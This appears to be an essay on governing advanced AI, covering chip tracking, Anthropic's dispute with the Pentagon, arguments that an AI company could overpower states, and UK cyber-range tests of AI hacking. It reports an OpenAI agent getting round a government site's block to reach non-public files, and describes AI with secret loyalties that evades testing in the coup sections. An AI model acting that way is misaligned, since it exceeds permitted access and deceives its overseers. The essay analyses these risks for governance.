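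If the higher estimate of 450,000 is right, smugglers moved more chips in two years than governments would miss worldwide under Plan A, assuming a total of 20 million. The 98.5% figure could still be right. American officials have been looking for these chips without China's help, whereas the deal would let them inspect Chinese data centres, and many smuggled chips are probably in buildings large enough to find. The world's stock will also be much bigger by 2029, so 450,000 chips will be a smaller share of it. But the AI Futures Project is relying on sales records, and smugglers specialise in making those inaccurate. A Chinese government that wanted a secret reserve could start with chips that American records don't show as being in China.

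Officials could use location verification to check where a chip is instead of trusting the paperwork. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the greatest distance the chip can be from that computer. This would help to expose a chip in Shanghai that should be in Singapore. If the owner has disconnected the chip, officials would learn only that it has stopped responding.

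An American export rule cannot stop Huawei from selling Chinese-made chips to a Chinese company, but it can slow Huawei down. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment both limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, despite heavy state support. China also seems willing to accept fewer American chips to protect its own industry. When President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank.

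Under Plan A, American auditors would work inside Huawei's suppliers and Chinese auditors inside Nvidia's. Tracking the chips this way is physically feasible because so few factories are involved. China's agreement is much less certain, and without it, the regime would track a shrinking share of the world's chips as Huawei's production grows.

### Training on scattered chips

A group that could not assemble thousands of chips in one place might try to link many small lots over the internet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run by mid-2026 had reached only about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, and it used AI chips in several places, not home computers.

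Slow connections are the main obstacle. In ordinary training, each chip or group of chips works on different text and calculates a small adjustment to every weight in the model. The chips then have to combine their adjustments before any of them can start the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, they would exchange about 2 TB per step. A home connection that sends 100 megabits per second would take 44 hours to send that much, so 50,000 steps would take about 250 years. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster.

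Memory is a further problem. Training typically needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the computer has to store the adjustments and some running averages as well as the weights. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 TB, the combined memory of more than 650 RTX 4090s. Each card could hold only a small part of the model, so the computation for each piece of text would have to pass through hundreds of homes and back before the model could learn from it.

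Developers can cut the 250 years of sending data to six months by having each site train its own copy of the model for 500 steps before sharing. The copies drift apart in the meantime, so the model learns somewhat less from each step. More importantly, every site needs enough memory for a whole copy, so the method helps somebody with a dozen hidden clusters of AI chips much more than somebody with a million hacked laptops. For Plan A, this means the untracked chips don't all need to be in one building to be useful.

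The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is hundreds of millions of devices, and Alexander argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret. The estimate won't hold indefinitely, because at current growth rates the computing power of the world's consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s, and an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. The plan would address this by capping sales or having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

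AI chips are also less distinct from consumer chips than the H100's price suggests. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Those chips do the same kind of arithmetic as an H100, but more slowly and with less memory. Regulators would have to draw a line between the two and keep moving it as gaming cards improved.

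### How long better algorithms would leave the controls working

Tracking works only as long as training a dangerous AI takes a lot of hardware. Alexander accepts that once university-grade equipment is enough to train one, a deal between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few small clusters. He expects hardware requirements to fall that far within a few decades.

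Cheaper chips alone would bring that day closer. Alexander estimates that the price of computing falls 30% a year. At that rate, what costs $12 billion now would cost about $340 million in ten years. Better algorithms would bring it closer still. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a secret project with a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies once had could match their old models in about five years.

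So Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would steer companies towards improvements that come from more computing or depend on particular hardware, which others can't easily copy. But the plan also makes companies publish their research, which a secret project could read. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan reports that Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

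Another commenter doubted that regulators could manage it. He imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to find out whether an Indian company's paper on user experience concealed a real advance, while also answering complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone reached the president, other companies would have copied the technique. He trusted governments far more to control physical objects, so he suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but that 100,000 hidden chips would then matter more, because nobody would have a stronger legal AI to counter them.

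Like Plan A, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with tracked chips and limits on training measured in FLOP. It would also prohibit dangerous AI research by law, which would close a gap in Plan A but require governments to police what scientists work on.

Everyone in this debate accepts that a very efficient new method would defeat the controls, but they disagree about how likely one is. Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to fit on a gaming computer, thinks researchers will eventually find such a method. The AI Futures Project answers that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that breakthroughs that work with little computing power have been rare. That is a fair argument against expecting a sudden leap, but it is less reassuring about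 steady progress, which can also make ten-year-old limits useless. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, is right to treat the continued need for large amounts of computing power as one of the assumptions the whole plan depends on.

### What the United States already requires

Some of the measures the plan relies on are already in place. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check who their customers are, much as banks do, and to prove that those customers check theirs. Chipmakers must also vouch for physical security at their customers' customers and send chips to an independent laboratory to confirm that they are no more powerful than reported. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the American government.

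These rules gave officials more information about chips, but they accompanied a decision to sell more of them to China. In December 2025 Trump had announced that approved Chinese firms could buy the H200 if the US government got 25% of the revenue. FDD describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously export to China.

The rules are good evidence that a government can impose detailed duties on the chip trade without much public resistance. Alexander, who follows AI chip news, does not remember hearing of them at the time. The rules are weaker evidence that a government can enforce those duties. At the start of December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as facing a choice between deals with China and firm enforcement, and predicted something in between.

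American controls are also one-sided. An analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a Commerce Department rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need American approval before it could seek an export licence. Applicants would have to disclose sensitive information, such as the purpose of the data centre, and the Americans would disclose little in return. Under Plan A, the United States would have to accept the same scrutiny from China, and the January rules set no precedent for that.

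The AI Futures Project has since made a more modest proposal. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that leading AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. This needs neither a treaty nor a halt switch. It would show officials how known data centres are used, but would not reveal unknown ones.

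### Controlled medicines and the surveillance state

Critics of Plan A have called it a global panopticon, after the prison design in which a guard can watch every cell. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and people who don't handle or use the medicines hardly notice the rules.

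He argues that chips should be easier because fewer factories make them and their owners are bigger. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. He also thinks that critics overlook the surveillance they already live with. Banks report suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in Canada months later. Plan A would stop AI companies from keeping consumers' conversations.

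The comparison with drug regulation works well for the early years, when the rules would cover a few factories and a few thousand large buyers, but less well later. Drug regulators can tolerate some pills reaching the black market because each pill harms only a few people and is soon used up. Untracked chips last for years, and owners can pool them. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines to stay effective, eventually including home computers. Alexander concedes that stopping this technical progress entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian. He proposes making advanced AI safe before then, so the plan avoids a surveillance state only if about ten years is enough time to do so.

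A pharmacy has no equivalent of the halt switch. A government that can stop any large data centre has far more power over AI companies than the United States had in June 2026, when it needed a legally doubtful letter to get one model withdrawn. It could use that power against a dangerous project or against a company that displeased it. It would also have given a rival the same power over its own data centres. If American tax offices and courts came to rely on AI in those data centres, China could interrupt their work by withholding a message. Other countries would have even less say. Alexander describes them as observers with something short of a real vote, who would get access to AI, some data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following rules that the two governments wrote.

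## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the power of AI companies

Plan A assumes that governments can give AI companies orders. Some writers doubt that governments will still be able to do so once they need a company's AI to defend themselves. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 model for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic has spent most of that year in a dispute with the American military over who decides how the military uses Anthropic's AI.

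### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed more than the public version's, including offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets with no person involved. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

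That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a political reason for the ban on surveillance and a mostly technical one for the ban on autonomous weapons. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up. He said autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but that today's AI was too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. His objection to surveillance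 is the more unusual of the two, because arms makers might warn that a product isn't ready for some use but much less often tell an elected government that something legal is wrong.

The Pentagon objected mainly to depending on a supplier with its own policies. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other companies had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Anthropic had expected officers to call it for permission if they needed an exception during an operation. Anthropic had already set two conditions and could add a third, perhaps during a war. In court the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

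### The designation and the lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put government orders first. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

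Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from the companies that supply its chips and data centres. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower. As Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Pentagon.

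Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would. The company can't change Claude or shut it down once it is running on military systems. Michael had also emailed Amodei the morning after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

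The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. It applied a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

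The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer an agency's researchers. This was weak evidence about the military version. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, according to the California ruling. Anthropic also worked with officials to fix the problem.

Neither court found that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and the courts were partly judging different risks. Lin was right that the company cannot disable a Claude model that the military already has. But the military depends on Anthropic for every new version, and Anthropic decides what each version will refuse to do. A government that adopts a Chinese open model depends on its developer for new versions in the same way.

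On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over its contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In early December the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling does not stop other agencies from using it.

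### How much each side needed the other

The designation hurt Anthropic less than Hegseth's announcement had suggested. The company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, roughly twice investors' valuation in June. The next day Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battle-management software, which would be much broader limits than the two bans in the court record.

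The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude at once. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how the government could use Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws. But the Pentagon had switched to OpenAI within days of the break with Anthropic, so it never depended entirely on one supplier.

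OpenAI says its contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the bans mean roughly the same thing in both companies' contracts, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. The Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them. OpenAI says that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone. In a leaked memo, Amodei instead called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that Anthropic was out of favour for not supporting Trump.

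### Noah Smith and Dean Ball

The economist Noah Smith sided with the state, though he disliked how Hegseth had behaved. His Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that a state must have a monopoly on force to make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. AI companies expect their products to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons. A company that insists on full control of such a product is therefore asking to own something like a private nuclear arsenal, and no government could be expected to agree. Smith thinks the companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

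Smith quotes Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and considered the government's conduct an abuse of power. Ball agrees that private companies shouldn't set policy for the military and that the Pentagon was probably unwise to accept Anthropic's terms. But since it had accepted them, he thinks it should have cancelled the contract and explained why. He argues that when the government threatens to ruin a company for refusing new terms, every other company learns that its property is safe only while the government doesn't want it. Ball and Hammond's publisher, the Foundation for American Innovation, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

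Smith and Ball agree more than they seem to, because Smith is mostly writing about future AI and Ball about a contract in 2026. Neither thinks Claude rivals the American armed forces today. Anthropic declined to sell a service for two purposes but claimed no force of its own, and the Pentagon bought a similar service elsewhere. Smith's argument would be much stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, because that company could then limit what the state could do by refusing to sell.

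A third option is for Congress to decide. A law on military AI could ban or permit mass surveillance, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth would make the final decision. Weber's definition of the state allows private owners of dangerous things as long as the state sets the terms. The dispute went as far as it did partly because no such law existed.

In Mann's terms, the government used despotic power against Anthropic and lost some infrastructural power as a result. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he banned it. If other companies conclude that selling to the Pentagon puts their whole business at risk, the military will have fewer suppliers and will depend more on those that remain.

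### Cotra's argument that a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes how one company could become that indispensable. Her argument has five steps, and only the first two rest largely on things that have already happened.

1. People need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is partly observed. Software developers already use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with AI. Cotra's other examples, such as drone police who stop drone assassins, are still hypothetical.
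2. The leading companies are close together. This is observed. Cotra puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.
3. AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in ability. AI already does some of this research, but a runaway acceleration is an assumption. Cotra thinks there is a "good chance" of it.
4. No other AI can defend against the leader's, so the police and the armed forces come to rely on one company. This is assumed.
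5. The company turns its position against the state. It could train the AI it sells to the government to obey the company, so that officials would in effect be working with double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the American military. This is also assumed, and Cotra calls the weapons "plausible".

The third step is the least familiar. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI makes research twice as fast, that lead amounts to six months of ordinary progress, which a customer might hardly notice. If AI makes research 20 times as fast, it amounts to five years. The rival will reach the same point three months later, but by then the leader will have moved further ahead. The argument depends heavily on how much research speeds up, and on whether a shortage of chips or slow experiments hold it back.

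A leading AI company would also have trouble keeping its lead. If it sells its best model, rivals can train on the model's answers, as Chinese companies reportedly do, but withholding the model means giving up the income that pays for its chips. Cotra's scenario works only if the company can afford to keep the model secret for long enough to become unbeatable.

### Coups with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains in more detail how a few people could turn such an advantage into political control. It argues that even dictators need other people's cooperation, but that AI far better than today's could remove that need in three ways.

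A leader could replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots then follow illegal orders.

An AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of a company might tell its AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually the military would buy AI that passed every test and was still loyal to the company. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive several generations of models and careful military testing.

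Finally, a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses experts at planning, hacking and weapons design. They wouldn't necessarily need factories to arm themselves, because they might be able to take over the state's existing robots and drones. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

A coup is different from a loss of state capacity. People who seize a government usually want its tax offices and police to keep working, and AI that never disobeys would make those institutions more effective. A successful coup would therefore be more likely to produce a despotic Leviathan than an absent one. A company weakens a state if the government stays in office but can no longer carry out a decision the company dislikes. The first half of Cotra's fifth step could lead to either a coup or a weaker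 state, because AI that secretly obeyed its maker might overthrow the president or might only investigate its maker's taxes poorly.

Presidents and generals could use the same methods, so stronger government control of AI does not remove the danger. Forethought's advice partly supports both sides of the Pentagon dispute. Forethought recommends that companies write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and train their AI to follow the law, which resembles Anthropic's position. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers to make coups harder, which would also make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's terms. The Washington court's ruling makes the first recommendation harder to follow, because it lets the Pentagon exclude a company whose model is trained to refuse some requests.

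### What states can still do

For now, states have many ways to control AI companies. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 withdrawn in one evening, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a competitor. Police can enter an office or a data centre, and the companies still need sites and electricity on some state's territory. A company secretly building weapons would also need materials, factories and staff, although it could avoid needing them by hacking the state's own weapons.

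Nationalising AI companies would go further. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has predicted that this will happen if Silicon Valley takes office jobs and refuses to help the military. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch says partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The US government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay a fair price for what it takes. Anthropic alone, at its November valuation, would cost roughly a third of a year's federal revenue, and the government would still have to persuade the engineers to stay.

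Nationalisation would protect the state from the company but would give whoever ran the government sole control of the most powerful AI. Forethought advises against putting all advanced AI development in one project unless other risks make it necessary. If a state nationalised AI to avoid losing capacity, society might no longer be able to restrain its leaders.

All of these powers work best early. A government can switch suppliers only while rivals sell something comparable, and it has no reason to seize a company if it doesn't know what the company's private models can do. If research accelerated as much as Cotra thinks possible, a court case that lasted from March to December would take far too long. In the real dispute, the delay did little harm because no company had a decisive lead.

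### The East India Company

A company has overpowered states before. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 under a royal charter. In 1757, at Plassey, it defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers, helped by an enemy general who had agreed to hold back his troops. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and governed much of the subcontinent.

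The East India Company remained subject to the British state. The company came close to bankruptcy in 1772 and asked for a government loan, and Parliament imposed new rules on it the following year. In 1784 Parliament put the company's political decisions under a government board. It ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. Much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857. The next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and troops to the Crown, and the company dissolved in 1874.

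The company conquered states abroad while remaining subject to its home state, which had granted its charter and whose navy protected its ships. By analogy, an American AI company would be a greater danger to a small country that relied on its models than to the US government. The small country could not send police to the AI company's offices or write the laws that governed it.

But a government may have much less time to control an AI company. Parliament took 85 years to go from its first serious rules for the East India Company to taking it over, while Cotra's scenario could unfold in months. The East India Company also depended on soldiers who could turn against it, as many did in 1857, and AI that obeyed only its maker would remove that check.

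The East India Company had political influence in London as well, because men who came home rich from India bought seats in Parliament. AI and defence executives can now shape American policy more easily. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology, and named Elon Musk and the weapons maker Palmer Luckey among its leaders. A federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque" and ordered the government to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The government still has formal control of the panel, since Hegseth created it and can presumably close it, but executives who help decide what the military buys have less need to overpower the government.

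### Cotra's two remedies

Keeping several companies level with each other could prevent Cotra's scenario. She doubts that anyone could manage this precisely, and a tighter race would leave companies less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in two other measures.

The first would require a company to sell any model that it uses internally. The government and the company's rivals could then buy the same AI, and nobody could build up a secret lead. Criminals could buy it too, so the rule would reduce the danger from a few companies but increase the danger from millions of users. A strict version would have stopped Anthropic from limiting Mythos 5 to trusted organisations. Forethought's version, in which companies share their best AI with several independent parties, would avoid much of this problem, but somebody would have to choose the parties. Under either version, a seller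 with more chips would still have an advantage over its buyers.

Cotra's second measure would require companies to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training it to do otherwise. This directly addresses the double agents, but laws can be vague, and an AI might have to decide during an operation whether an order was legal. The Pentagon, which has already excluded one supplier partly because its model might refuse orders, would probably not welcome that. The law can also permit serious abuses. An AI trained only to obey the law would have carried out the surveillance that Amodei objected to, if his account of current law is right.

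Both measures need an outsider to check what companies run and how they train it. Inspectors could check the first by looking at how a company uses its chips. The second is harder to check. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very difficult to detect, especially for inspectors whose own AI is weaker than the AI they are inspecting. A government that wants such inspectors would have to train them and give them good tools before any company pulled far ahead.

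## Cheap cyberattacks and the state's ability to protect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests many leading AI models before release, and in 2026 much of its work was about hacking. AISI measures how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone and what the attempt costs, so its results are the most direct evidence so far on whether cheap AI makes it harder for a state to protect people.

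### The simulated networks

AISI tests models on imitation computer networks called cyber ranges, giving each model a starting point and a target. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to cross. In April Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, became the first model to finish it. In AISI's tests it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had also got through a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

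AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for the business, the administrators and the researchers, and software on the machines watches for attacks. The model had to take control of the research section. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no way through deliberately left by its designers.

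On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the costs.

| Reported | Model | Network | Successful runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
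| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 | not given |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none succeeded |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

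GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. These prices cover only the use of the model. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. Even if only one attempt in a hundred worked, each successful break-in would cost $16,800, much less than criminals can demand from a company whose systems they have locked.

### What the tests leave unknown

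AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same result. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests because both models are closed, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

The range also had no active defenders, so although its protective software ran automatically, no person or AI responded to the alarms. In a real company, a security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and disconnect it. AISI did not test whether the model could avoid detection or move faster than such a team. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

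A setup error made the task easier still by letting the models reach the protected machines inside the network from the start, though without any passwords. An attacker would normally have to break into an internet-facing machine first. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

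Other features of the test probably made it harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the old, forgotten equipment that weakens many company networks. Haigh thought its network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level. The results are therefore more worrying for organisations with poor security than for those with staff watching their networks day and night. A government can probably afford such staff for its ministries and power grid, but not for every dentist and small manufacturer.

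### Agents on government websites

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a government system, although no one had asked it to. OpenAI was testing the agent with a research question about public spending on medicines in Australia. When a government statistics site blocked its access to some of the data, the agent got round the restriction and reached non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI said the agent had seen combined health statistics and the names of internal files, but no patient records.

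The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities are now investigating why their systems missed it.

OpenAI's agents also reached several American government websites, with less serious results. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents collected public data from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Another agent used login details it had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.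 The research group Transluce found that an agent, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach, and the Education Department found no damage.

None of these events stopped a government from doing anything. But in the Australian case, the state learned of a break-in only because a company chose to report it, and the company could do so because the agent ran on systems it could review. If someone's private copy of an open-weight model did the same, no company would be able to review its activity and notify the state.

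An attack in Britain apparently did more harm. Engadget reported in December that some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services had been down for days after an AI-powered hack. Cheap cyberattacks can make it harder to pay pensions even though hardly anyone resists paying them, because the department has to defend its computers against people who have no interest in pensions.

### The theft from Binance

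On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, probably the biggest theft of its kind. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group working for North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). President Trump said nobody yet knew whether North Korea was responsible, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026), and North Korea has denied earlier accusations. But two companies that trace cryptocurrency had independently named the same group within a day.

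If the FBI is right, the main beneficiary was a state, North Korea. Money from such thefts is believed to help pay for its nuclear weapons and missiles. The tracing company TRM Labs estimated that about $2.7 billion had been frozen or otherwise put beyond the thieves' reach, according to KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. That would leave about $3.6 billion. By comparison, another tracing company linked North Korea to just over $2 billion of thefts in the first nine months of 2025. Sanctions have cut North Korea off from most trade, but it has found another source of revenue, and the governments that imposed the sanctions could not prevent it.

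The theft provides much less evidence about cheap AI, because the attackers prepared for months and relied largely on deceiving employees. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said that most of the steps did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. In his view, the new element was Binance's own AI tool, which the attackers used to reach two more engineers' computers. Tax offices and ministries that give AI tools wide access to their systems could create the same weakness.

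By making serious cyberattacks easier, AI may even reduce the advantage of states like North Korea, which already employ skilled hackers. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to companies in April that the most serious attacks had depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that AI was changing this. People who previously could not carry out such attacks have the most to gain.

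### Finding flaws and repairing them

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on timing. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some let outsiders in. Attackers and defenders search for these flaws in much the same way, so a model that makes searching easier helps both.

After a defender finds a flaw, the people who maintain the software must confirm that it is real, then write and test a repair. Everyone who uses the software must then install the new version. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it against anyone who hasn't.

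Suppose a repair takes 60 days to reach most users. If defenders find the flaw 60 days before any attacker does, most users are protected in time. If both sides find it on the same day, attackers have 60 days to exploit it. Defenders with an equally good model can therefore still fail to protect users in time, unless they get the model earlier or deliver repairs faster.

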